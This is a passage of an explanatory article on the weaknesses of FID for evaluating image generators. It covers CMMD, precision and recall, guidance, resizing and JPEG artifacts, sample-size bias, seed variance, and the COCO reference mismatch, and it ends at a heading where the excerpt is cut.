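Jayasumana and colleagues proposed CMMD, which uses the Gaussian kernel on features from a large version of CLIP. They set σ to 10 and multiply the result by 1,000 to make it easier to read. A lower CMMD is better. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned pictures with complex scenes, whereas ImageNet photographs each have one prominent object.

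### The Muse test

To check CMMD against human judgment, Jayasumana and colleagues used Muse, a Google text-to-image model that fills in a grid of picture codes over several rounds. One part of the model produces a small picture and another enlarges it. The full version used 24 rounds for the small picture and 8 for the enlargement. They made a deliberately worse version by stopping the first part after 20 rounds and the second after 3.

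Each version made one picture per prompt for 1,633 prompts, starting from the same random numbers so that the content would match. Three people judged each pair, choosing the picture that looked better or stating no preference. A version won a comparison if at least two of the three chose it.

| Measure | Full model | Weakened model | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won | 92.5% | 6.9% | full |
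| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 | weakened |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 | weakened |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 | full |

FID improved by 14 per cent when the pictures got worse. The win rate measures how consistently people saw a difference, not how large it was. Because the pictures in each pair had the same content, even a slight loss of sharpness could produce a lopsided win rate. The team also computed the distances using COCO captions but showed people pictures made from a different set of prompts. These points affect the size of the disagreement between FID and people's judgments more than its direction, since fewer rounds should make the pictures worse for both sets of prompts.

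FID and CMMD also disagreed within a single run. Over Muse's eight enlargement rounds, the pictures visibly improved and CMMD fell each time, but FID rose. Over the last five of Stable Diffusion 1.4's 100 denoising steps, CMMD fell steadily, while FID rose in the last two.

To test the metrics without human judges, the team damaged Muse's pictures. They converted each picture into a grid of codes, gave each code a 20 per cent chance of being replaced with a random one, and turned the grid back into a picture. The damage was plainly visible, yet FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02, while CMMD worsened from 0.721 to 1.190. FID rose with damage in Heusel and colleagues' tests, but that damage was coarser. Random codes produce more complicated distortion, with plausible local texture in the wrong places.

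Both tests moved FID, which was around 20, by about three points in the wrong direction. An error of that size could reverse the order of many text-to-image models with similar scores, but it is much too small to explain GLIDE's lead of nearly 15 points over the earlier zero-shot entries.

The tests also don't show whether FID's features or its distance is at fault, because CMMD replaces both, as *TRIG* (2026) points out. KID changes the distance but keeps the Inception features, and it too gave the weakened model the better score. This suggests that the features contributed more to the error. But KID's cubic kernel misses some differences that a Gaussian kernel would detect, so a better distance on the same features might still have matched human judgments. Separating the two causes would require testing a Gaussian kernel on Inception features and a Fréchet distance on CLIP features, and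 the Muse test included neither.

Lee and Kim's results also suggest that the problem lies in the features. In their test, extra denoising steps raised FID mostly through changes along the feature direction that separates cluttered scenes from simple ones, so the rise doesn't seem to come from anything the mean and covariance missed.

### Precision and recall

CMMD isn't limited to comparing two moments, as FID is, but it is still a single number. *CADMA* (2026) objects that a better FID or CMMD score can't show whether a model's pictures are more realistic, more varied or both.

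Generators with different faults can have the same FID. Suppose FID is computed from one feature, the real pictures have a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones have the correct mean. FID is then 1 both for a generator with a standard deviation of 1, which makes pictures that are too much alike, and for one with a standard deviation of 3, which makes some that lie far outside the real range.

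Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, measure the two faults separately. They take 50,000 real and 50,000 generated pictures and compute features with VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier. Around each real picture they place a sphere just large enough to reach its third-nearest real neighbour. Together, the spheres mark out the region of feature space that real pictures occupy. Precision, their measure of realism, is the share of generated pictures that fall inside at least one sphere. Recall, their measure of variety, is the share of real pictures that fall inside spheres drawn the same way around the generated pictures.

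In an example with one feature, each picture's sphere reaches its second-nearest neighbour. Five real pictures lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 12, so their spheres cover −2 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3, 1 to 5 and 2 to 22. Generator A makes four pictures, at 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8. Each falls inside at least one real picture's sphere, so precision is 100 per cent. The generated pictures' spheres together cover only 0.8 to 2.2. That range contains two of the five real pictures, so recall is 40 per cent. High precision with low recall is expected from a generator whose pictures are realistic but too similar.

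Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used the two measures to show how FID balances realism and variety. They compared four settings of StyleGAN, a GAN that makes portraits. The first two used truncation, which trades variety for realism. With heavy truncation, the faces were excellent but nearly alike, and FID was poor. With milder truncation, the faces were still good and more varied. The third setting, which StyleGAN's makers had chosen for its FID, added more variety but also distorted some faces. It had by far the best FID. In the fourth, the faces were varied but nearly all broken, and FID was about the same as with milder truncation.

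In this case, at least, FID gives a lot of weight to variety. The team found a similar pattern when they changed StyleGAN's design. The versions with the best FID tended to have high recall, and those with high precision had worse FID. But FID can give variety little weight when the real pictures hardly vary. BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, had very low recall for lemons and broccoli, yet its FID for them was good, because missing most of a small amount of variation raises FID only slightly.

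### Density, coverage and outliers

A single unusual picture can distort both precision and recall. In the example above, the real picture at 12 is far from the others, so its sphere is huge. Suppose generator B makes pictures at 7, 14, 16 and 18. All four fall inside that sphere, so precision is 100 per cent. The generated picture at 7 is far from the other three, so its sphere stretches from −2 to 16 and contains all five real pictures. Recall is therefore also 100 per cent, even though B made nothing close to the four real pictures between 0 and 3.

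To deal with this, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) proposed density and coverage in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*. Density replaces precision, which only checks whether each generated picture falls inside at least one of the spheres around real pictures. Density counts how many of these spheres contain each generated picture, then divides the total by the number of generated pictures and by k, the number of neighbours that each sphere reaches. Generated pictures in a crowded part of the real cloud fall inside many spheres, so they count for more. Coverage replaces recall and is the share of real spheres that contain at least one generated picture. Unlike recall, it doesn't use spheres around generated pictures, because generated pictures include more outliers.

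| Generator | Pictures at | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 | 100% | 40% | 2.0 | 80% |
| B | 7, 14, 16, 18 | 100% | 100% | 0.5 | 20% |

Density and coverage put A far ahead. Their expected values are also known for a perfect generator, whose pictures come from the same distribution as the real ones. Its expected density is 1, and its expected coverage approaches 1 − 1/2ᵏ as the sets grow. Naeem and colleagues use 10,000 pictures and k = 5 neighbours, which gives an expected coverage of about 0.97. By contrast, they found that a perfect generator's precision and recall depend on the data when they compared artificial bell curves with features of portraits.

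Chen (2026) compared two independent sets of 2,500 portraits from the same StyleGAN2 model and found a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.75 between them. When Chen applied strong truncation to one set, its precision rose to 0.96 and its recall fell to 0.22. Images drawn only from the densest part of the reference distribution can therefore have higher precision than images drawn from the whole distribution.

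Density and coverage also have problems. In the example, adding a second real outlier at 13 doubles B's density from 0.5 to 1, the value for a perfect generator. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) describes the same weakness and limits the radius of the spheres to reduce it. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports that density becomes unreliable as the number of pictures grows. Under certain conditions it tends towards 1, so it would no longer separate good generators from bad ones.

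Other researchers object to using only two values. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) uses a curve of the possible combinations of precision and recall, with the usual two values as its extremes. If the curves of two generators cross, neither is better overall. *Position* (2025) argues more broadly that all current measures of realism and variety are flawed and that using them carelessly can lead to wrong conclusions about the models.

 

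FID detects some losses of variety better than recall does. Chen compared sets of only 200 CIFAR-10 feature vectors, repeating each test 300 times. When one set lacked two of the ten classes, a test based on FID detected the difference in 93 per cent of trials and one based on recall in 10 per cent. When Chen instead pulled all the vectors 5 per cent closer to their average, the recall test detected the change in 68 per cent of trials and the FID test in 8 per cent. These results may not hold for the usual 50,000 pictures, but they are a reason to use recall alongside FID rather than in place of it.

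### BigGAN and guided diffusion

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, reported precision and recall for the best-known step from GANs to diffusion. Their model is ADM, and its main rival was BigGAN-deep, a deeper version of BigGAN. They computed the scores of both with the same code and the whole training set as the reference, so the comparison is unusually clean. These are the results for ImageNet pictures of 256 × 256 pixels:

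| Model | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| ADM, no guidance | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| ADM, guidance scale 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| ADM, guidance scale 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| ADM, guidance and upsampling | 3.94 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

FID fell by 34 per cent from BigGAN-deep to ADM with a guidance scale of 1. Recall nearly doubled while precision fell slightly, so by these measures the whole gain was in variety. The pattern was the same at 128 × 128 pixels, where recall rose from 0.35 to 0.59 and precision fell from 0.86 to 0.78. At 512 × 512, recall rose from 0.29 to 0.42 and precision barely changed.

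Dhariwal and Nichol drew the same conclusion from the pictures. They judged the two models' samples to be similar in quality, but found that ADM's included kinds of pictures missing from BigGAN-deep's, such as close-ups of ostrich heads, single flamingos and a tench with no person holding it.

Some models had high recall before ADM, however. VQ-VAE-2, a 2019 model that is neither a GAN nor a diffusion model, had a recall of 0.57 in the same comparison, but a precision of only 0.36 and an FID of 31.11. The earlier diffusion model iDDPM had a recall of 0.62, but its FID of 12.26 was still well behind BigGAN-deep's. ADM came close to a GAN's precision without the usual loss of variety. The break was therefore in recall relative to the best GAN, and in precision relative to earlier non-GAN models. A chart of the best FID includes only record holders, so it shows the step from the best GAN to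 ADM but not the step from the earlier non-GAN models.

The pattern on ImageNet also doesn't hold for pictures of bedrooms, horses and cats, where ADM without guidance improved on the best GAN in both precision and recall. On bedrooms, precision rose from 0.59 to 0.66 and recall only from 0.48 to 0.51.

The small drop in precision on ImageNet is doubtful evidence about realism. BigGAN-deep's precision may be high partly because its pictures vary so little, as with Chen's truncated portraits. Human judgments also conflict with the precision scores. The judges in Stein and colleagues' study found guided ADM's pictures much more realistic than BigGAN's. The step in 2021 therefore probably improved realism as well as variety, but the precision scores did not reflect the improvement in realism.

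### How guidance moves FID

The ADM rows in the table all come from the same trained diffusion model, except the last, which uses one model to make a 64 × 64 picture and another to enlarge it. Without guidance, the shared model's FID is worse than BigGAN-deep's, but with a guidance scale of 1 it is much better. So whether a chart shows diffusion overtaking GANs at this point depends on a sampling setting.

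Dhariwal and Nichol's guidance uses a second network, a classifier that they trained on noisy ImageNet pictures. At each denoising step, the sampler shifts the picture in the direction that raises the classifier's probability for the desired class. The guidance scale s multiplies this shift, which in effect raises the probability to the power s. Suppose the classifier gives one picture of a corgi a probability of 0.9 and an odder one 0.6. Guidance favours the first by a factor of 1.5 at a scale of 1, and by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, at a scale of 10. A higher scale therefore produces more typical corgis and fewer unusual ones, so the pictures become clearer and less varied.

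*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) removes the need for a classifier by combining two noise predictions, one made with the class and one without it. Raising the guidance scale has the same kind of effect as it does with a classifier.

With too little guidance, many pictures are unrealistic, and with too much, they are too similar. Both faults raise FID, so it is best at an intermediate scale. Chen found the same pattern in DiT-XL/2, a later diffusion model, on six ImageNet classes. FID was lowest at a scale of 2, compared with 1, 4 and 8. At a scale of 1, recall averaged 0.75 but precision was between 0.4 and 0.65. At 8, precision reached as high as 0.89, while recall fell as low as 0.025.

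Precision and recall don't determine FID, though. At a guidance scale of 10, ADM slightly beats BigGAN-deep on both, yet its FID is worse (9.11 versus 6.95). FID also depends on how many pictures of each kind a set contains, whereas precision and recall mostly depend on which regions of feature space the pictures cover.

People tend to prefer pictures made with more guidance than the amount that gives the best FID, because they look at only one or two pictures at a time. A judge who sees a single excellent corgi can't tell that the generator makes nearly the same corgi every time. When Stein and colleagues tested DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model from 2022, with stronger guidance, its pictures looked more realistic, but their FID would put the model far behind BigGAN on a chart.

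FID and human judgments can also differ at low guidance. In the same study, guided ADM with upsampling had a 60 per cent lower FID than ADM without guidance, but almost the same human error rate. Each error rate comes from a few dozen judges, so a difference of a few percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

Researchers usually report a model's FID at the setting that minimises it, as they did for GLIDE, but may show pictures made at another setting. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had noticed this in GAN papers by 2019. The papers reported an optimised FID, but their sample pictures almost always came from a truncated version of the model, which had less variety and often a worse FID. The FID on a chart may therefore not be that of the pictures that impressed people.

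## Resizing, sample size and random seeds

Two people can measure the same generator and report different FIDs, because the formula leaves several practical choices open. They have to decide how to resize the pictures, which file format to save them in, how many to generate and which random numbers to start from. Some of these choices move the score by a few hundredths of a point, but others move it by 20 points, even when nobody could see a difference in the pictures.

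### Aliasing

Inception-v3 accepts pictures of 299 × 299 pixels. A portrait of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels must shrink by a factor of about 3.4 in each direction, so each new pixel stands for about 12 old ones. A good program averages all 12, which is like blurring the picture slightly before shrinking it. A crude program keeps only one pixel in 12, which turns fine patterns into false ones. Suppose a shirt has black and white stripes one pixel wide. A program that keeps every fourth pixel in a row picks only black pixels or only white ones, so the shirt comes out plain black or plain white instead of grey. This error, called aliasing, makes hair and glasses look noisy in portraits.

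The common FID programs for PyTorch and TensorFlow, two machine-learning libraries, come close to the crude method. They use bilinear interpolation, which blends the four pixels nearest to each sampling point. This works well for enlarging a picture or shrinking it a little, but shrinking it by a factor of 3.4 ignores most of the original pixels. The averaging area should grow with the shrinking factor, but these programs keep it fixed. TensorFlow has an option that corrects this, but it is off by default and the FID code doesn't turn it on.

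Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) measured the effect on FID in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*. They shrank real portraits from FFHQ with PIL, a Python image library that does adjust the averaging area, to make the reference set. Then they shrank the same portraits by other methods and computed the FID between the two versions, which ought to be zero. They repeated the test with portraits generated by StyleGAN2.

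| Method for the second set | Area grows with the factor | FID of the real portraits | FID of StyleGAN2 portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIL, bicubic (same as the reference) | yes | 0 | 2.98 |
| PIL, bilinear | yes | 0.64 | 4.03 |
| TensorFlow, bilinear | no | 4.34 | 7.45 |
| PyTorch, bilinear | no | 4.36 | 7.45 |
| Nearest pixel only | no | 7.43 | 10.67 |

Real photographs shrunk with PyTorch have a worse FID than StyleGAN2's portraits shrunk with PIL, even though the reference set contains the same photographs. Such a mismatch in resizing can easily happen when one group publishes the mean and covariance of the real images and another group compares them with generated images that it resized with different code.

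The mismatch between PIL and PyTorch adds about 4.4 points to FID in both columns. If it adds a roughly fixed amount in general, it inflates low scores by a much larger percentage. It makes StyleGAN2's FID two and a half times as high, but it would raise a score of 28 by only 16 per cent.

Resizing real and generated images with the same method removes most of the problem, but the score still depends on the method. StyleGAN2's FID on FFHQ is 2.98 with PIL's bicubic method and 2.75 with PyTorch or TensorFlow. On MetFaces, a collection of faces from works of art, it is 65.3 with PIL and 57.5 with the others. The PyTorch and TensorFlow methods, which cause aliasing, give lower scores, probably because PIL's more careful shrinking preserves more of each picture and leaves more differences for FID to detect.

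The text-to-image scores of 2021 mostly come from pictures of 256 × 256 pixels, which are enlarged to 299 × 299 for scoring. Enlarging causes no aliasing, but researchers also shrink photographs earlier, when they prepare a dataset. Parmar and colleagues shrank the FFHQ photographs to 256 × 256 pixels by several methods and trained StyleGAN2 three times on each version. The average FID was 6.21 with PIL's bicubic method and about 5.1 with PyTorch or TensorFlow. Lower FID is better, so the generators scored better when trained on the PyTorch and TensorFlow versions, even though aliasing had visibly damaged those photographs. Parmar and colleagues suspect that the aliased photographs are easier to imitate because they retain less of the original detail.

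Authors sometimes warn readers about differences between programs. *Multi-Tailed, Multi-Headed, Spatial Dynamic Memory refined Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2021), a GAN paper, notes that one competitor's FID came from an unofficial PyTorch program and is not directly comparable with scores from the official code. Resizing may not be the reason, since PyTorch and TensorFlow gave almost identical scores in the portrait tests. The two programs could also contain different copies of Inception-v3, a difference that changed the Inception Score by 11 per cent in Barratt and Sharma's test.

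Careful resizing doesn't fix FID's other faults. Jayasumana and colleagues used it in their tests of Muse, and the weakened version of the model still got a better FID score than the original.

### Compressed files

JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail and some colour information that people hardly notice. Its quality setting goes up to 100, and the Python library PIL uses 75 by default. Parmar and colleagues saved real 256-pixel portraits at quality 75 and measured an FID of about 21 between these and uncompressed copies, although the two versions look the same to a person. StyleGAN2 scores about 3 on this dataset, and recent methods typically differed by less than 1 point.

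Compression can also improve a score. The LSUN church photographs are JPEG files saved at quality 75, so a generator has to imitate their compression artifacts too. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on these photographs. Its pictures had an FID of 4.00 when saved without loss and 3.48 when saved as JPEGs at quality 87. The generator had apparently learned some of the artifacts, and saving its pictures as JPEGs added some of the missing ones. Saving them at quality 75, like the photographs, would have made the artifacts too strong. On FFHQ, whose files are uncompressed, any compression made the FID worse.

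A researcher could get the 13 per cent gain on churches by changing a single setting after training. In a table of results, the generator would appear to have improved, though its pictures had only lost information. Rounding colour values to whole numbers, which any ordinary image file requires, changes FID by less than 0.01.

These details can also affect which model researchers keep. Parmar and colleagues scored successive snapshots of one model, and several versions of StyleGAN2 trained on only 2,000 faces. In both cases the ranking depended on the resizing method. They published a program called clean-fid that standardizes the resizing method, along with precomputed statistics for common datasets, and advise researchers to store new training images in a lossless format.

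### DALL·E's rank at five levels of blur

DALL·E reduces each block of 8 × 8 pixels to one of 8,192 codes. Its transformer can then model mostly the layout and main objects, but the pictures lose details such as fur, lettering and thin lines. A slight blur hides this loss, and it put DALL·E ahead of the earlier models in the test by Ramesh and colleagues. They also tried stronger blurs, which have a larger radius.

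DALL·E's developers published their results only as a chart. In *CogView* (2021), Ding, Yang and colleagues read approximate values off it to compare DALL·E with their own text-to-image transformer, which had a similar design. *CogView2* (2022), which introduced that model's successor, added more models to the comparison.

| Model | No blur | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 4 | Radius 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
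| AttnGAN | 35.2 | 44.0 | 72.0 | 108.0 | 100.0 |
| DM-GAN | 26.5 | 39.0 | 73.0 | 119.0 | 112.3 |
| DF-GAN | 26.5 | 33.8 | 55.9 | 91.0 | 97.0 |
| DALL·E | 27.5 | 28.0 | 45.5 | 83.5 | 85.0 |
| CogView | 27.1 | 19.4 | 13.9 | 19.4 | 23.6 |
| LAFITE | 26.9 | 23.0 | 18.7 | 15.7 | 14.8 |
| CogView2 | 24.0 | 19.7 | 16.8 | 17.2 | 17.2 |

Without blur, DALL·E ranks third among the four models that Ramesh and colleagues measured, one point behind DM-GAN and DF-GAN. It ranks first at every blur radius they tested. Its lead over DF-GAN is 5.8 points at radius 1, 10.4 at radius 2, 7.5 at radius 4 and 12 at radius 8, but much of this growth reflects the rise in all the scores. As a share of DF-GAN's score, the lead is largest at radius 2, at 19 per cent, compared with 8 per cent at radius 4 and 12 per cent at radius 8.

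There is no correct blur radius, and the choice also changes the ranking of later models. Without blur, CogView2 has a better FID than CogView and LAFITE. CogView is the best of the three at radii 1 and 2, and LAFITE is the best at radii 4 and 8.

Comparisons between the upper four rows and the lower three are risky. Every score OpenAI measured rises steeply with blur, while CogView, LAFITE and CogView2 all score lower at radius 8 than without blur. NÜWA, also measured outside OpenAI, is an exception, as its score rose from 12.9 to 24. Blurring both sets of pictures should remove differences between them, so it is hard to see why DALL·E's distance would triple while a similar model's falls. The teams may have applied the blur differently, although Ding and colleagues used the same FID code as OpenAI. Ding and colleagues also picked the best of 60 pictures for each caption and raised their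 contrast by a factor of 1.5 before scoring them. CogView's 61-point lead over DALL·E at radius 8 is therefore weak evidence that its pictures were better.

A chart of blurred scores would also end too early to show much about diffusion models. *CogView2* gives only unblurred scores for DALL·E 2 and the GAN XMC-GAN.

### Why fewer pictures give a higher FID

FID computed from a limited number of pictures is too high on average, an error called finite-sample bias. Suppose the generator is perfect, so that a single feature has mean 0 and variance 4 in both real and generated pictures. The feature's average over 100 generated pictures will still miss 0 by some random amount. FID squares the difference between the means, so errors in either direction increase it. The average squared error is the variance divided by the number of pictures, which is 4/100 = 0.04, although the true distance is 0.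 Each of the 2,048 features adds an error of this kind, and errors in the covariance add more.

Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, derived the general rule. FID is a smooth function G of averages over the generated pictures. Write I for the true value of such an average and ξ for the error from using only N pictures. The error is zero on average, and its average square is C/N, where C depends on how much the generated pictures vary. For a small error,

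G(I + ξ) ≈ G(I) + ξG′(I) + ½ξ²G″(I)

Averaged over many possible samples, the middle term disappears, because the positive and negative errors cancel. The last term doesn't, because a square is never negative. This leaves

FID from N pictures ≈ true FID + K/N, with K = ½C·G″(I)

K depends on the generator because both C and G″ do, so two models tested with the same number of pictures can have different amounts of bias.

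This can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, model A has a true FID of 10 and K = 100,000, while model B has a true FID of 11 and K = 20,000.

| Number of pictures | FID of A | FID of B | Apparent leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 13.0 | B |
| 30,000 | 13.3 | 11.7 | B |
| 50,000 | 12.0 | 11.4 | B |
| 80,000 | 11.25 | 11.25 | tie |
| unlimited | 10.0 | 11.0 | A |

At 30,000 images, the usual number for COCO, the worse model scores 1.6 points better. Repeating the measurement with new images wouldn't help, since the bias is the same every time.

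Chong and Forsyth trained an early type of GAN twice with the same design and found that which of the two had the better FID depended on the number of pictures used to compute it. They concluded that researchers should not compare generators by FID at any fixed number of pictures.

They also proposed removing the bias by estimating the FID for unlimited pictures. If the bias is K/N, a plot of FID against 1/N is a straight line, which reaches that value at 1/N = 0. In the invented example, A scores 14 with 25,000 pictures and 12 with 50,000. Doubling the number of pictures halves the bias, so the 2-point drop means that 2 points of bias remain and the true FID is 10. Chong and Forsyth fitted the line through 15 scores, each from at least 5,000 pictures out of a pool of 50,000. The line accurately predicted the FID they later measured at 100,000 pictures for all the GANs they tried.

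The advice against all comparisons at a fixed number of images is too strong, at least for models whose scores are far apart. Jayasumana and colleagues measured the FID of two versions of Muse. The full version scored 21.40 with 30,000 images and 20.16 after extrapolation, and the weakened version scored 18.42 and 17.19. The bias was 1.24 points for the first and 1.23 for the second, a K of about 37,000 for both, so it almost entirely cancelled. However, two versions of one model are likely to have similar biases, and models of different types may differ more.

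Comparing scores from different numbers of pictures is much riskier. Chong and Forsyth note that some authors use 10,000 pictures and others 50,000. With a K of 37,000, the bias would be 3.7 points for 10,000 pictures and 0.7 for 50,000, so the same model would look 3 points better when scored on 50,000.

Jayasumana and colleagues also measured the effect of sample size for Stable Diffusion 1.4, using random subsets of the 30,000 COCO captions. FID was much higher for small subsets, and a reliable value required more than 20,000 images, whereas CMMD hardly changed with the number of images. Researchers who track FID during training often want a quick score from a few thousand images, but they can't compare it with a score from a finished paper.

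### Training the same model again

The random numbers used for sampling also cause some variation in FID. Chong and Forsyth computed FID 50 times for each of five GANs, with 50,000 new images each time, and the standard deviation was only 0.04 to 0.06 points. Because they used the same trained networks each time, their results don't measure how much FID would vary if the networks were retrained from scratch.

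Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, tested this with SiT, a close relative of diffusion models, on ImageNet. They trained 25 networks by the same recipe, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a computer's random choices. They then generated images with each network using ten further seeds, which gave 250 scores. These ranged from 33.59 to 35.69, and the networks' average scores ranged from 33.75 to 35.42.

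The standard deviation of FID was 0.44 points between separately trained networks, or about 1.3 per cent of the average FID. Between samplings of the same network it was 0.14 points, or 0.4 per cent. Retraining therefore moved FID 3.2 times as much as resampling. A margin of error based only on repeated sampling of one network leaves out the larger source of variation.

Dufour and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time to find where the variation came from. Varying only the noise added to the pictures at each training step produced 77 per cent of the full standard deviation, varying only the network's initial values produced 67 per cent, and varying only the order of the training pictures produced 51 per cent. These figures total more than 100 per cent because the effects overlap and standard deviations don't simply add. When the team fixed all three and trained 24 more times,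 small rounding differences in the hardware still produced different networks, but their FIDs varied by only 0.05 points.

Larger models and longer training didn't make FID more repeatable. Across four model sizes and training runs of up to 2 million steps, the standard deviation stayed between 0.7 and 2.1 per cent of the average. Using the best guidance scale for each network and sampling seed reduced the average FID of the 25 networks from 34.7 to 7.4, and the standard deviation from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent of the average. But it also changed the networks' ranking, and 8 of the 25 moved by at least five places.

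A lucky random seed can look like technical progress. With the largest SiT model, the unluckiest network needed 2 million training steps to reach the FID that the luckiest reached after 1 million. Researchers who trained each method only once could report this difference as a doubling of training speed.

Dufour and colleagues advise readers to treat differences of less than about 2 per cent as inconclusive. This threshold is rather lenient for comparing two single training runs, because both vary. If each run has a standard deviation of 1.3 per cent, the standard deviation of their difference is about 1.8 per cent, and two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 2 per cent over a quarter of the time. A threshold of 3 to 4 per cent, which the paper also mentions, is safer. Record scores need even more caution, since researchers may train several networks and publish the best. The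 best of the 25 networks scored nearly 3 per cent below the average without any improvement in the method.

All these percentages come from one family of models on one dataset. The variation may be larger or smaller for text-to-image models, and few groups could afford to train a large one 25 times to measure it.

### Which errors could fake a break

The errors differ greatly in size, and the table lists them roughly from largest to smallest relative to the score. The estimate of the error from the number of pictures uses Muse's K of 37,000.

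| Source of error | Test case | FID | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression of one set only | real portraits | 0 to about 21 | seven times StyleGAN2's FID |
| Blur radius | DALL·E, no blur and radius 8 | 27.5 to 85 | +209% |
| Different resizing for the two sets | StyleGAN2, portraits | 2.98 to 7.45 | +150% |
| Resizing of the training photographs | StyleGAN2, portraits | 5.1 to 6.2 | +22% |
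| 10,000 pictures instead of 50,000 | Muse (estimate) | 20.9 to 23.9 | +14% |
| JPEG compression to match the dataset | StyleGAN2, churches | 4.00 to 3.48 | −13% |
| Another resizing method for both sets | StyleGAN2, portraits | 2.98 to 2.75 | −8% |
| Retraining | SiT, ImageNet | 34.7 ± 0.44 | ±1.3% |
| Resampling | SiT, ImageNet | 34.7 ± 0.14 | ±0.4% |

Differences in resizing, number of pictures or dataset preparation could create a false break between papers. Mismatched resizing is perhaps the most dangerous, because it can happen by accident and can't be detected from the published score. On faces, where good models score around 3, correcting such a mismatch would more than halve the FID. The number of pictures and the preparation of the dataset could shift FID by one or several points, enough to change a ranking but not to halve a score. Random seeds matter mainly for the small improvements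 that papers report over their closest competitors.

Published COCO scores for older models show how large the total error can be. The GLIDE paper lists FIDs of 32.64 for DM-GAN and 21.42 for DF-GAN, while the DALL·E team measured about 26.5 for both. DM-GAN is therefore 6 points worse in the GLIDE paper and DF-GAN 5 points better, though the two papers agree on AttnGAN to within half a point. Different versions of the models may explain part of this, but the variation from retraining and resampling is far too small to explain it. The choice of scores also changes the apparent rate of progress before 2021. From AttnGAN to DF-GAN, FID fell by 14 points according to the GLIDE paper and by about 9 according to the DALL·E team, and a slower earlier rate makes any later step look more like a break.

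GLIDE more than halved DALL·E's zero-shot FID, a fall of over 15 points. Random seeds can't explain a fall that large. Sample size can't either, because at 30,000 pictures DALL·E's K would have to exceed GLIDE's by more than 450,000, about 12 times the K of Muse. Heavy JPEG compression of only one model's pictures could produce a gap of this size, but there is no sign that OpenAI treated its two models so differently. The fall is therefore very probably a real change in the distance that FID measures. Among models trained on COCO, LAFITE's lead of 1.2 points over XMC-GAN is much less secure, because it could come entirely from differences in how the teams prepared their pictures and how many they used.

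## COCO photographs as the reference set

A model's zero-shot COCO FID improves when its pictures become more like the photographs in COCO, which doesn't always make them better. This matters more for later models, whose developers also wanted art, polish and readable lettering.

### Snapshots and short captions

COCO consists of amateur photographs of people and objects in everyday settings. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) list ten COCO captions in *Pick-a-Pic*, including descriptions of a man on a moped on a dirt road, a woman cutting a cake and a small kitchen with its pantry door closed. Each photograph has five captions, and evaluators typically pick one at random. In a few captions, the writer only reported that they couldn't see the image, and Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) had to discard these in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*.

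Kirstain and colleagues also ran a web app where people typed their own prompts and chose between two generated pictures. Users asked for a panda as a mad scientist, a giant ninja teddy bear, and a melting ice cream cone that creates a river through a city. The team argues that people mainly use image generators for fiction, which cameras can't capture. The users came from social media such as Reddit and Discord and may not be typical, but other people are also unlikely to ask for scenes as ordinary as a closed pantry door.

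Hardly any COCO captions call for an illustration or a poster, so a model that draws well gains nothing from it in the zero-shot test. Spelling a shop sign correctly probably gains it very little either, since the sign fills a small part of the picture. Making attractive pictures can even worsen a model's score. If the model makes every kitchen look like a magazine photograph, its average features move away from those of COCO's cluttered kitchens, and FID rises. Lee and Kim's results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 show this kind of shift.

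*Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) attributes its own models' scores of 19.34 and 18.74 to this mismatch. Three quarters of their 36 million training pairs had long captions, averaging 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 17 in COCO. Another part of the training data was mostly stylised art. The explanation is plausible, but it favours the paper's own models, and the paper doesn't test it by training the same model on COCO-like data.

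### SDXL's reversal

SDXL is an open text-to-image diffusion model that Stability AI released in 2023. Its denoising network has 2.6 billion parameters, three times as many as the one in Stable Diffusion 1.5 or 2.1. An optional second network, the refiner, cleans up local detail. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) asked people to pick their favourite picture from four versions.

| Version | Share of votes |
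|---|---|
| SDXL with refiner | 48.44% |
| SDXL | 36.93% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7.91% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 6.71% |

The two SDXL versions together won 85 per cent of the votes. Podell and colleagues then computed FID on 10,000 COCO image–caption pairs, and SDXL scored worst of the three models. They plotted each model over a range of guidance scales, so a single badly chosen scale is unlikely to explain the result. A chart of COCO FID would therefore show SDXL as a step backwards.

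The team worked on SDXL, so it had reason to trust the vote over the metric. Picking a favourite also measures appeal, which is different from resemblance to a photograph, and the paper doesn't say that the vote used COCO captions. But such a large lead in the vote is hard to dismiss, and FID showed none of it.

Composition may be one cause. When developers crop training pictures, they often cut off part of the subject, and earlier Stable Diffusion models learned to produce cats with missing heads. SDXL takes the position of the crop as an extra input. Podell and colleagues set this position to zero when generating pictures, which puts the object in the centre. Users presumably like centred objects, but COCO's snapshots are often less tidily composed. The team did not test whether this setting affects FID.

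In the same paper, they still used FID on ImageNet to choose among three ways of handling small training images, reasoning that Inception-v3 had been trained on ImageNet.

### A correlation of −0.9

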